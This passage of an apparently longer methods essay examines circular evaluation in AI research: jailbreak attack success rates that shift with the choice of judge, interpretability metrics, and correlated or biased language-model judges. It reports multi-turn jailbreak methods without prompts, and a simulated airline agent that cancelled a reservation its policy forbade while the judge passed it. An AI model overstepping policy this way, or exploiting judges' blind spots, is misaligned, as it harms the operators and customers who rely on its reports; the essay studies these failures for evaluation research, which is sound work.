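| Crescendo | 74.2 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 19.0 |
| CoA | 92.5 | 49.1 | 81.1 | 20.8 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 43.4 | 35.2 | 25.8 |
| FITD | 86.8 | 17.6 | 71.1 | 12.0 |
| XTeaming | 87.9 | 72.6 | 56.6 | 37.7 |

On GPT-5, CoA and FITD have the two highest self-reported attack success rates. When all three judges must agree, XTeaming ranks first and FITD last. CoA and FITD use yes-or-no judges, which Zhang and colleagues consider more permissive than the five-point scale that the other three attacks use.

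Humans didn't label these replies, so the true success rates are unknown. Requiring all three judges to agree also lowers the ASR whenever one of them misses a real success. If each judge recognized 80 percent of real successes and their misses were independent, all three would recognize only 51 percent. FITD's fall from 86.8 to 17.6 therefore doesn't mean that 80 percent of its successes were false. The table is stronger evidence that the ranking of attacks depends on the judge.

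The number of tries also affected the ranking. Cutting the limit on exchanges with the model from 50 to 10, and allowing fewer retries and restarts, reduced ActorBreaker's self-reported attack success rate on GPT-4o from 64.8 to 30.8 percent. Crescendo's rose slightly, from 74.2 to 79.3 percent.

Zhang and colleagues then combined parts of Crescendo and XTeaming into a new attack, which had the highest ASR on 19 of 21 models. For this comparison they went back to using only the five-point judge. The new attack takes its control procedure from XTeaming, which uses scores from a five-point judge to decide what to try next, while Crescendo relies on signs of refusal. Some of the new attack's lead over Crescendo could therefore come from being guided by the same kind of score used to measure its success.

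### When another judge does the final scoring

The choice of guiding judge doesn't always matter. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran attacks using more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. In their main experiments, the attacking model was also the guiding judge, so it graded the replies to its own prompts and used the grades as feedback.

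To find out how much the inner judge, which ranks the attacker's prompts, contributed, Panfilov and colleagues ran one attack with two fixed attackers, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B, and varied the ability of the inner judge. The attack success rate stayed nearly constant when an attack counted as successful if any of its 25 tries worked. When only the prompt that the inner judge ranked highest counted, more capable judges led to a higher success rate. They conclude that the inner judge affects which prompt the attacker selects but not how good the prompts are.

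This is evidence against the worry that a poor judge will misdirect a search. If the weaker judges had steered the search toward harmless replies, it should have found fewer successes in 25 tries.

But the HarmBench classifier, which took no part in the attack, gave every reply its final score, so the study doesn't show that an inner judge can safely score its own search. Weaker inner judges agreed less with the HarmBench classifier, so using them for the final count would probably have changed the ASR. The result also covers only 25 tries, which give a search far fewer chances to find a judge's errors than thousands of training steps or 10,000 samples would.

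The HarmBench classifier can still accumulate false positives over 25 tries, but Panfilov and colleagues' results suggest that it made few on the strongest models. When the tested model was far more capable than the attacker, the ASR didn't exceed 20 percent. If errors were independent and equally likely for every request, the classifier must have wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.9 percent of those models' harmless replies. In Gao's data, the share wrongly flagged was about 16 percent, which again shows how much a judge's error rate depends on the replies it scores.

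Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, also used different scorers for training and testing. They trained an attacking model with rewards from a language-model judge, which used written criteria for each goal. For goals seen in training, a larger language model scored the test using criteria produced in the same way. For new goals, they used detectors that had played no part in training, taken from the open-source testing tool garak.

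The trained attackers outperformed the untrained model on both kinds of goal. On the familiar goals, some of the improvement could come from exploiting weaknesses in the criteria. This is much less plausible for the new goals, because the garak detectors would have to make the same mistakes as the judge that supplied the rewards.

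## When a shared assumption is acceptable

Padmakumar and colleagues used the garak detectors as a separate scorer, but researchers can't always bring one in. They also sometimes have good reasons for using a metric that shares the method's assumption. They can argue that the metric defines what they are looking for, that it checks whether training worked, that the method only approximates a slower procedure, or that every test assumes something.

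### When the metric defines the target

In the film review example, deleting "dull" lowered the probability by 0.45, and the check repeated the same deletion. A defender of the check could argue as follows:

1. An explanation is faithful if what it claims about the model is true.
2. A score of 0.45 for "dull" claims only that deleting the word lowers the probability by 0.45.
3. Deleting the word is therefore the right test.

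If the second premise is true, nobody is claiming anything about how much the classifier relied on "dull", so there is no need to assume that the fall in probability measures that reliance.

Shanklin and colleagues support part of this argument. They call faithfulness "incompletely specified". It requires an explanation to be accurate about the model's behavior but leaves open what the explanation claims. For example, a list of important words could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that those words are enough to produce it. The comprehensiveness metric tests the first claim, and the sufficiency metric tests the second.

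They describe each metric by a *specification* with three parts:

- The *comparisons* are the altered inputs that the metric sets beside the original.
- The *assessment* is the rule for how far the model's response to each one counts in the explanation's favor.
- The *aggregation* combines the assessments into one number.

Infidelity uses random perturbations as its comparisons, assesses the squared error of the predicted fall in the model's score, and aggregates by averaging. Comprehensiveness and AOPC both assess the fall itself, but they use different comparisons. Comprehensiveness removes one chosen set of words, while AOPC removes larger and larger sets.

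Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published metrics in this form. They conclude that the metrics disagree mainly because researchers have filled in the three parts differently, not because some metrics measure an agreed quantity badly. In a made-up model with four features, they construct three explanations so that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different one best. More data would not settle which explanation is best, so researchers have to justify how they fill in the three parts by what the explanation is for.

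*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of how the uses of explanations differ. A patient who wants to lower a predicted cardiac risk needs a list in which every item would change the prediction. A scientist exploring protein interactions can discard false leads but may never notice what the list left out.

### Credit-denial notices

Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to the notices that American lenders send to people they turn down. Official guidance requires the reasons in these notices to accurately describe the factors the lender scored, but it doesn't require the lender to explain how or why each factor counted.

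Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons:

1. Group related features into factors, such as credit history.
2. Compare the applicant's predicted risk with that of an approved reference profile.
3. Divide the difference among the factors using Shapley values.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues then work out a metric that ranks notices exactly as this procedure does. Its comparisons replace groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values. Its assessment pairs the resulting fall in risk with the fraction of the notice's factors in the group, and its aggregation is the correlation between the two. Among notices of the same length, the procedure's choice always gets the top score, so that score would be worthless as evidence for the procedure. Shanklin and colleagues instead use the metric to identify the choices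 the bank would have to defend.

Sources differ on which reference profile to compare an applicant with. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their procedure with a favorable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor, but the procedure allows others. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a profile close to the approval line, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of approval. One of the regulator's examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score.

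The bank would also have to defend how it treats factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice that lists two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. If the credit-use figure was a mistake, correcting it alone would lower the score by 4, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

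Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem, but like leave-one-out, it could miss both of two factors when either one is enough to trigger a penalty. Shanklin and colleagues don't choose between the two rankings. Another removal test couldn't settle the choice, because both rankings already describe the effects of removals correctly.

### What readers take the explanation to claim

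The weak point of the defense is its second premise, because most people who read an explanation want to know more than what a deletion does. Jacovi and Goldberg take a faithful explanation to be one that reflects the model's true reasoning process. They find three assumptions behind the tests that researchers use for this:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
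- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" places tests that erase words under its third assumption, that different parts of the input contribute independently to the model's reasoning. The paper doesn't necessarily endorse this assumption, and phrases such as "not bad" violate it because "not" changes the effect of "bad". A researcher who sees that deleting a word lowers the probability, and concludes that the model reasoned from that word, is therefore relying on an assumption that the deletion doesn't test.

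Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the model more often when it is right and make better decisions. The system succeeds if its stated target is to help users, but telling them that the highlighted words had influenced the model would still be false.

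There is some evidence that published papers treat a metric such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions that the claim needs. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers on model internals. Five did this, and three did so in part. The other two were critiques of such methods.

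Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand and one person coded them, so "eight out of ten" can't be taken as an estimate for the field. They also report that two coders found no section on these assumptions in any of 30 papers. This adds little evidence, because the coders worked from abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, and such a section would normally be in the main text.

One of the ten papers, by Makelov and colleagues, shows why the wording matters. Patching a direction that seemed to represent a feature changed the model's behavior as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it. The claim that patching the first direction changed the behavior was true, but it didn't follow that the model normally used that direction.

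This defense works for anyone who makes claims only about the effect of a removal. But the metric then no longer tests leave-one-out, which has already measured that effect. It still tests methods that estimate the effect another way, such as from gradients, because those estimates can be wrong.

### Reconstruction as a check on training

The second, more modest defense is that a good score is necessary for success, though it may not be sufficient. If a sparse autoencoder has found all the features in a layer, it should be able to rebuild the layer's activations. An autoencoder that rebuilds them badly has therefore failed, and researchers can discover this without knowing the true features.

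A test can be very useful even if it can only provide evidence against a method. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point about checking whether similar inputs get similar explanations. A single bad case counts against a method, but proving it faithful would require checking a vast number of inputs.

However, close reconstruction is necessary only for a *complete* list of features. A dictionary of 100 entries could contain 100 real features and still rebuild activations badly because thousands of others are missing. Some activations may also not be sparse sums of features, in which case even the right dictionary would leave an error. An explained variance of 0.000 means that training failed, but 0.70 is harder to interpret without knowing what the right dictionary would score.

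A high score has a different weakness, which is that another dictionary may score just as well. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call a set of hypotheses that can't be distinguished using the available evidence an *equivalence class*. The true and merged dictionaries in the "Paris" example both had an explained variance of 1, so they belong to the same class under that metric. According to Joshi and colleagues, reconstruction shows that an autoencoder has found a sparse description of the activations, but not that it is the only one. Lin and Liu cite a finding by Leask and colleagues that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

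The defense also applies to red teaming, but while a poor score counts against an autoencoder, a poor score for an attack can easily be mistaken for evidence that the model is robust. If the judge's score never rises during a search, the model may be hard to attack, or the search may be broken. A low attack success rate is therefore reassuring only if the same search has succeeded against a model with known weaknesses.

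### Approximations of a slower procedure

Attribution patching uses gradients to approximate full patching. Comparing the two shows when the gradient estimate is wrong, so the comparison is not circular even though both methods use the same counterfactual activations.

Suppose a component outputs 6 on the original prompt and −1 on the counterfactual one. The logit difference is 3 whenever the component's output is above 2, and it falls steadily to 0 as the output drops from 2 to −1. At 6 the slope is zero, so attribution patching estimates the effect as

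(6 − (−1)) × 0 = 0.

The logit difference falls by 3 under full patching. The comparison exposes a serious error, and repeating it on many connections would show how common such errors are.

Shapley values are another example. Computing them exactly for 20 features can require the model's output on all 2<sup>20</sup> (just over a million) subsets of the features. Researchers therefore often estimate them from a sample of subsets. They can check these estimates against exact values on short inputs, where the full calculation is feasible.

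In both cases, the comparison tests only whether the shortcut gives nearly the same answer as the full procedure. If it doesn't, the score drops. The method and the metric still share the untested assumption that the full procedure measures the right thing.

The objection is that people may mistake a good approximation for a good explanation. Lin and Liu list several assumptions behind patching. One is that patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. If a backup head takes over, full patching underestimates the main head's importance, and an estimate that matches full patching perfectly will make the same error.

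Mueller and colleagues found evidence for this concern in practice. Exact patching did far worse than attribution patching at finding their known circuit, so matching exact patching more closely would probably have made attribution patching worse at that task. They ran exact patching on fewer examples, which may explain some of the gap.

Even so, this is the strongest of the four defenses, because the comparison can fail and researchers can state precisely what it tests. The comparison supports a claim such as "attribution patching estimates the effect of full patching to within 10 percent on these prompts". Researchers need other evidence to determine whether patching identifies what the model normally uses.

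### The regress of evaluators

The last and broadest defense is that every test assumes something, so no test is fully independent, and it is unfair to criticize a metric for sharing an assumption with the method it scores.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, makes a related argument mathematically. An evaluator sorts everything it sees into groups whose members it can't tell apart, so its verdict can't depend on differences within a group. Only a second evaluator that draws finer distinctions can reveal what the first one misses, but the second has limits that only a third could reveal, and so on. Mahran concludes that this regress has no natural end point, whether the evaluators are people or language models.

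In one of the paper's examples, each worked solution to a problem has either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes 20 kinds of solution. A judge that reads only the final answer sorts them into ten pairs. It can't tell valid reasoning from flawed reasoning that reaches the same answer, no matter how detailed its instructions are. A second judge, which reads only the reasoning, sorts them into two groups of ten. Together, the two judges can distinguish all 20 kinds.

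The regress means that no evaluator is perfect, but some combinations of evaluators are still better than others. Mahran proves that adding a monitor makes a group of monitors more discerning exactly when the new monitor separates two cases that the others all confuse. In the example, adding another copy of the first judge would achieve nothing, while adding the second judge doubles the number of kinds that the evaluators can distinguish. The regress is also too narrow for the defense, because it concerns only the distinctions that evaluators can draw and not every assumption behind a test.

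*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that using one language model's judgment to justify another's output is circular, and that neither a better model nor calibration can fix this. The warning is reasonable when the second model merely repeats the first one's opinion, but the claim about calibration is too strong, because calibration can bring in evidence from outside the models. For example, Gao compared the HarmBench classifier with human labels, which could have shown that the classifier was useless. The classifier's error rates may change on new replies, which limits how far the calibration applies but does not make it circular.

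Philosophers of science have had much the same argument about physics. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend held that evidence is always "theory-laden", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998). Even reading a thermometer depends on a theoretical concept of temperature.

*The Theory-Ladenness of Experiment* (Franklin, 2015) considers a case where a shared assumption causes trouble, in which someone uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when they get hotter. The thermometer works only because mercury expands when it gets hotter, so the instrument depends on the hypothesis under test. Franklin's solution is to calibrate it against a thermometer that holds a gas at constant volume and does not depend on that hypothesis.

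A useful check on a method can make many assumptions, as long as it doesn't need the one in question. The gas thermometer has assumptions too, such as that the pressure of a gas at fixed volume rises with its temperature. The defense that every test assumes something doesn't show that every test makes this particular assumption.

The philosopher Ian Hacking gives a similar reason for trusting microscopes. When instruments that work on different physical principles show the same pattern of dots in a cell, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the dots were an error common to all of them. Deciding which instruments are different requires a theory of microscopes, but that theory doesn't have to include any assumptions about dots in cells.

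Such differences can be harder to establish between language models. Mahran cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Two judges from different companies could therefore still share many errors. The reply refutes the claim that independence is impossible, but anyone who relies on a second test has to show that its assumptions are different.

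### Matching the conclusion to the test

Each defense protects a narrow conclusion, which suggests that reports should state their conclusions no more broadly than the shared assumption allows. *LLJ Cards* (2026), which proposes a form for documenting the use of language models as judges, similarly warns that users of such judges sometimes draw conclusions that their results don't support. It asks them to disclose the limitations of their evaluation.

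Seth and colleagues' refusal circuit provides a case to practice on. Someone who saw only its score of 85 percent might write:

> We found the circuit that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

A version that respects the shared assumption would be longer:

> On our test prompts, this circuit recovered 85 percent of the difference in refusal between harmful and harmless requests when we replaced everything outside it with counterfactual activations. It did not preserve refusals when we used zeros instead.

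The new version specifies the replacement values, because the result depends on them. It limits the claim to the prompts the researchers tested. It also drops the phrase "the circuit that makes the model refuse", since other circuits might score equally well and the model might normally refuse by another route.

Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate the same limits. If activations at a layer predict whether a model will refuse, researchers can say refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say the intervention works under the conditions they tested. They can't yet say they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks. An engineer who wants to remove everything outside the circuit would still have to test the smaller model on new jailbreaks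 before relying on its refusals.

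## What makes a test independent of the method

Running the smaller model on new jailbreaks could reveal that the refusal circuit is not enough, even if it scored well under patching. The result wouldn't depend on whether counterfactual activations are a fair substitute for everything outside the circuit, though a judge would still have to recognize refusals.

A test is independent only of particular assumptions. It is independent of an assumption *A* if the method could fail the test because *A* is false, and the more likely the method is to fail in that case, the more useful the test is. For a pass to be evidence that *A* is true, the method must be clearly less likely to pass when *A* is false than when *A* is true.

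Suppose a researcher ranks the words of a film review by deleting each in turn, then scores the ranking by replacing the top word with likely alternatives. If the classifier had reacted only to the gap in the sentence, the score should drop, because replacement leaves no gap. The test is therefore independent of the assumption that gaps are harmless. But the method and the test both assume that changing one word reveals how much the classifier relies on it. In "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", replacing one adjective may change the classifier's output as little as deleting it, because the other two remain.

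Using a new data set, another team or different software doesn't make a test independent of the method if the test still relies on *A*. Researchers have several ways to build a test that doesn't rely on *A*, but each can introduce its own assumption.

### Null baselines

Comparing a method with a null baseline, such as Sutter and colleagues' untrained networks, shows whether the method still scores well without the supposed source of its success.

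The same idea works for selection. A red team could shuffle the judge's scores before the search uses them, so that the search makes as many attempts but without useful guidance. If the attack success rate falls only from 60 to 55 percent, most of the successes came from making many attempts. Some of those successes may still be the judge's mistakes, and this baseline can't measure how many, because the same judge scores both searches.

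The comparison also assumes that nothing left in the baseline can make up for the missing part. The encoder could still learn in Korznikov and colleagues' frozen-decoder baseline, so a near tie between that baseline and the full method doesn't necessarily mean the metric is weak.

Beating a baseline doesn't show that a score measures the target either. Fully trained autoencoders had better reconstruction than the frozen versions, but they could have achieved this by finding merged directions like the one for "Paris". The comparison only rules out random directions as the source of the score.

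### Crossing every method with every metric

If two methods each resemble a different metric, researchers can score both methods on both metrics and measure the *home advantage*. Let *s*(*X*, *m*) be the score of method *X* on metric *m*, where *a* is the metric that resembles method *A* and *b* the one that resembles *B*. Then

home advantage = [*s*(*A*, *a*) − *s*(*B*, *a*)] − [*s*(*A*, *b*) − *s*(*B*, *b*)].

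In Ju and colleagues' AOPC scores, for example, leave-one-out led Marg by 0.064 under deletion. Under replacement, which resembles Marg's own procedure, it trailed Marg by 0.013, a swing of 0.077.

The subtraction cancels anything that makes leave-one-out better under both rules, and anything that raises both methods' scores under one rule. It doesn't show how much of the 0.077 belongs to each method. If both methods gain equally from being scored under their own rule, leave-one-out's lead without that advantage is the average of 0.064 and −0.013, or about 0.026. The choice of metric then matters about three times as much as the choice of method. With AUC, leave-one-out leads by 0.062 under its own rule and trails by 0.049 under the other method's rule, a difference of 0.111, and its average lead is less than 0.007.

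The order reverses on both AOPC and AUC, so the swing can't be explained just by one metric spreading scores further apart than the other. A wider spread would change the size of the gap, but not which score is higher.

A crossed design detects only the assumptions on which the metrics differ. Deletion and replacement both rely on the classifier's response to an altered sentence. If that response doesn't reliably show what the classifier uses, both metrics are wrong, and measuring the home advantage won't reveal the error.

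Judges can also favor answers from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families of language models. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own answers.

The gap between a judge's support for its own model family and its support for the others reflects the quality of the family's answers as well as favoritism. By this measure, Qwen's judge looked heavily biased (0.160) and Yi's looked unbiased (−0.004), but Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When the researchers shuffled the data so that no judge could favor its own family, the gap still averaged 0.084 for Qwen and −0.080 for Yi.

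Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers fixed and compared the judges. With ties counted as half a win, Qwen's answers won 62.0 percent of their comparisons under the Qwen judge and 54.4 percent under the other three judges. Yi's answers won 49.7 percent under the Yi judge and 42.1 percent under the other three. Both families thus gained 7.6 points from a judge in their own family, while Gemma gained 8.4 points and Llama gained 3.4.

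The advantage remained after the researchers controlled for which answers people preferred, although their two human raters agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. It may be an underestimate, because in 55.4 percent of cases a judge picked a different winner when the answers swapped places, and the researchers counted all of those as ties.

### Planted ground truth

When researchers build the right answer into the data or the model, a method can no longer score well just by agreeing with a flawed metric. But the way they build it in may rely on the same assumption as the method, in which case success doesn't show that the assumption holds in ordinary models. Korznikov and colleagues' sparse artificial activations carry this risk, as do the circuits that Gupta and colleagues planted by patching.

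It is safer to plant the correct answer using a procedure that the method doesn't use. Zhou and Shah, for example, planted words in film reviews, so they didn't need deletions to identify them. They only had to assume that the trained classifier relied on those words, and its accuracy on the altered labels could help confirm this.

Researchers can also build a test case that violates the assumption. To test an autoencoder, they might train a small network to store the day of the week as a position around a circle instead of along separate straight directions. They would know the right answer and could see how the autoencoder scores when the assumption is false.

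Testing the method on models that violate *A* gives an estimate of the pass rate that is usually missing from the likelihood ratio. Suppose a method passes on 18 of 20 models that satisfy *A* and on 12 of 20 that violate it. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.60 = 1.5, so a pass raises the probability of *A* from 0.50 to 0.60. A researcher who had built only the first 20 models would know the 90 percent pass rate but couldn't tell how weakly a pass supports *A*.

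The test still depends on the built models resembling ordinary ones. Results from a model built to violate *A* in one way are also weak evidence about other violations. For example, the autoencoder might fail obviously on a circle and still reconstruct a merged feature perfectly.

### Consequences on another task

A correct explanation of a model should help someone predict or change what the model does in situations that weren't used to produce the explanation. For the film classifier, a researcher could collect 200 new reviews containing "dull" and use the explanation to predict the classifier's outputs. Leaving the reviews unedited would keep missing words from distorting the test.

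Suppose someone uses an explanation of a model to predict its outputs on 200 film reviews and gets 170 right, or 85 percent. If a colleague ignores the explanation, guesses each output from whether the reviewer liked the film, and gets 168 right, the explanation has added one percentage point. Without that comparison, a test like this mostly measures how easy the task is. In *AxBench*, counting words detected concepts about as well as a well-chosen entry from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary did.

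The baseline should be the best simple method available, with as much data and tuning as the method under test. Even then, researchers have to assume that success on the task depends on identifying the target correctly. For example, a mislabeled dictionary entry might still steer the model well. But this assumption differs from the claim that close reconstruction means correct features, so the two kinds of evidence can support each other.

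For AI agents, the consequence may be a record of what the agent did. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. In one, a customer asked the agent to cancel a reservation, which the policy didn't allow. The agent canceled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and a language-model judge that read the transcript passed the conversation.

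Human annotators confirmed 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. Different versions of the judge passed 10 or 11 of them, and a stronger model passed 6. When the stronger model also received the policy, it caught all 11 but wrongly failed most of the conversations the agent had handled correctly. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the database recorded one.

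The rule's perfect result was almost guaranteed, since a forbidden change is nearly the same as a change the task didn't call for. The rule also used the benchmark's own notes on each task, which a real airline wouldn't have. When the judge assessed a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring of the final database in only 56.2 percent of cases. Asking the judge again would therefore have helped very little, while Im's rule helped because it used different information.

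### Judges that make the same mistakes

A second judge can catch the first one's errors only where it doesn't share them. Suppose two judges are each wrong with probability *e*, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. Then

*P*(both wrong) = *e*<sup>2</sup> + *ρe*(1 − *e*).

If two judges each have an error rate of *e* = 0.08 and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.64 percent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of *ρ* = 0.56, both are wrong 4.8 percent of the time, about seven times as often.

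Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI which of two answers was better. Each was right on 91 to 93 percent of the pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

A formula from survey statistics converts this correlation into an effective number of judges:

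*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

For three judges with *ρ* = 0.56, the formula gives 1.4. It describes how much averaging the votes reduces random variation in the judges' error rate. Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

When judges make correlated errors, each added judge helps less than the last. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had labeled each of the 1,000 items, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

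The nine judges all agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on well below 0.1 percent. Some of the items are ambiguous, so the human majority isn't always a reliable standard. But even on items where at least 80 percent of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the same problem with judges of harmful content. For several requests in its human audit, the four judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. The researchers also measured each judge's accuracy on the replies that the other three all misjudged. If errors were independent, a judge should be about as accurate on those replies as on any others. For three judges, accuracy instead fell from 54 to 17 percent, from 59 to 30 percent and from 51 to 23 percent.

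The drop is probably larger than it would be on ordinary replies, because the audit covered only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged. But researchers who use a second judge usually use it on flagged replies, so the drop on those replies is the relevant one.

Choosing judges from different companies is not a reliable fix. In Kohli's three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues had more success combining strong and weak models. The error correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07, and adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

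Weaker judges can add independence, but they also add errors. The majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0 to 91.5 percent, and the three leading models from different companies did better on their own, with 93.3 percent. On a set of safety questions where the leading models were less accurate, though, adding the small judges raised the majority's accuracy from 67.3 to 71.3 percent, the best result of any combination.

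People's errors overlap less, though still considerably. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. Human labels also can't expose a mistake that a judge learned from people. If annotators tend to rate confident nonsense as harmful and a judge trains on their ratings, new annotators will confirm the judge's errors.

### Judges related to the model they grade

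A judge may also prefer the same kinds of answers as the model it grades. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a common arrangement in which one language model writes training data for a second model and then judges that model. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained one copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Gemini then each judged the two copies against each other.

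The *preference leakage score* measures how far a student's win rate with its related judge exceeds its average win rate with both judges, as a percentage of that average. The researchers then average the result over the two students. If each judge gives its own student 60 percent of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40 percent, the score is 20 percent. They repeated the experiment with judges less closely related to the models that wrote the data:

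| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The decline suggests that more distant judges are fairer, but the lower score in the last row could also be because its judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were older models. If they judged less consistently than the other judges, the win rates would have moved toward 50 percent and the score would have shrunk even if their preferences were the same.

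Some of the shared taste seems to be stylistic. In a later run, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style while keeping their content.

A score near zero is hard to interpret. The pair of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 scored −0.1 percent with Mistral students and 1.7 percent with Qwen students, but pairing either model with Gemini gave a high score. Perhaps only Gemini favors its own students. Or GPT-4o and Llama may favor the same traits, in which case using one to check the other would miss the bias.

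Later results vary. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study in which eight models ranked eight answers to each medical question, reports that judges placed their own family's answers an average of 1.27 positions closer to the top than other judges did. That average includes judges ranking their own answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) adjusted judges' scores for human ratings and for the ratings of unrelated judges, and no family showed a detectable preference, with the largest difference at 0.035 standard deviations. A family connection is therefore a reason to measure a judge's bias, but it doesn't prove that the judge is biased.

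### Four answers to a charge of circularity

*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) addresses the charge of circularity. O'Herlihy and Català work at Reddit, where volunteer moderators remove posts that break a community's rules. They argue that scoring an AI moderator by its agreement with human decisions is unfair when the rules allow either choice. Their alternative, the *Defensibility Index*, is the share of decisions that an auditing language model considers at least plausibly supported by the written rules.

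On a random sample of decisions, the AI moderator had an F1 score of 45.7 percent against human labels but a Defensibility Index of 92.3 percent. According to the auditing model, the rules also supported 79.8 percent of the AI's decisions to approve posts that people had removed. An obvious objection, to which O'Herlihy and Català offer four replies, is that the index measures only what the auditing model will accept.

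An auditor that preferred the AI moderator's decisions would give them a high index, which is what happened. One argument for the auditor's independence, based on the size of the gap in the index, wrongly assumes that such an auditor would give them a low one. This preference is a practical concern because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite served as both moderator and auditor for at least part of the analysis. A lenient auditor could also produce the same gap without favoring any moderator.

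Another reply uses a survey in which 121 people rated how well the rules supported 30 decisions. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the auditing model's. This is the only one of the four replies that uses evidence from outside the auditing model, and people's ratings could have disagreed with the model's. But with only 30 decisions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. A rank correlation also can't confirm the 92.3 percent figure, because it would be perfect even if people were much stricter than the auditor, as long as they put the decisions in the same order.

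The third piece of evidence comes from an experiment that varied how fully the rules were explained. The auditor assessed the same 37,286 decisions from one community three times, once with only the rules' titles, once with short descriptions, and once with full explanations and examples. The share of decisions it rated ambiguous fell from 18.2 to 8.8 and then 7.4 percent. O'Herlihy and Català argue that an auditor following its own preferences would have given the same results each time.

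The experiment is independent of the assumption that the auditor takes the rules into account, because an auditor that ignored them would have failed, but it still depends on the auditor's judgment. An auditor can respond to the rules and still be too lenient, and the Defensibility Index barely moved, from 97.4 to 98.1 percent. A stronger version would give the auditor equally detailed rules from an unrelated community. If the index stayed near 98 percent, the auditor would be accepting decisions that the rules didn't support.

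Finally, the paper notes that the decisions the auditor labels ambiguous are also those on which its confidence signal varies most between runs. The labels and the signal come from the same model, although the paper describes them as different instruments. If the model misreads a rule, its label and its confidence may both reflect that misreading.

A separate experiment in the paper gives a better answer than three of these four. The researchers planted 123 decisions with the action reversed, such as approving a post instead of removing it, and their combined checks caught 115. An auditor that accepted nearly everything would have missed most of them.
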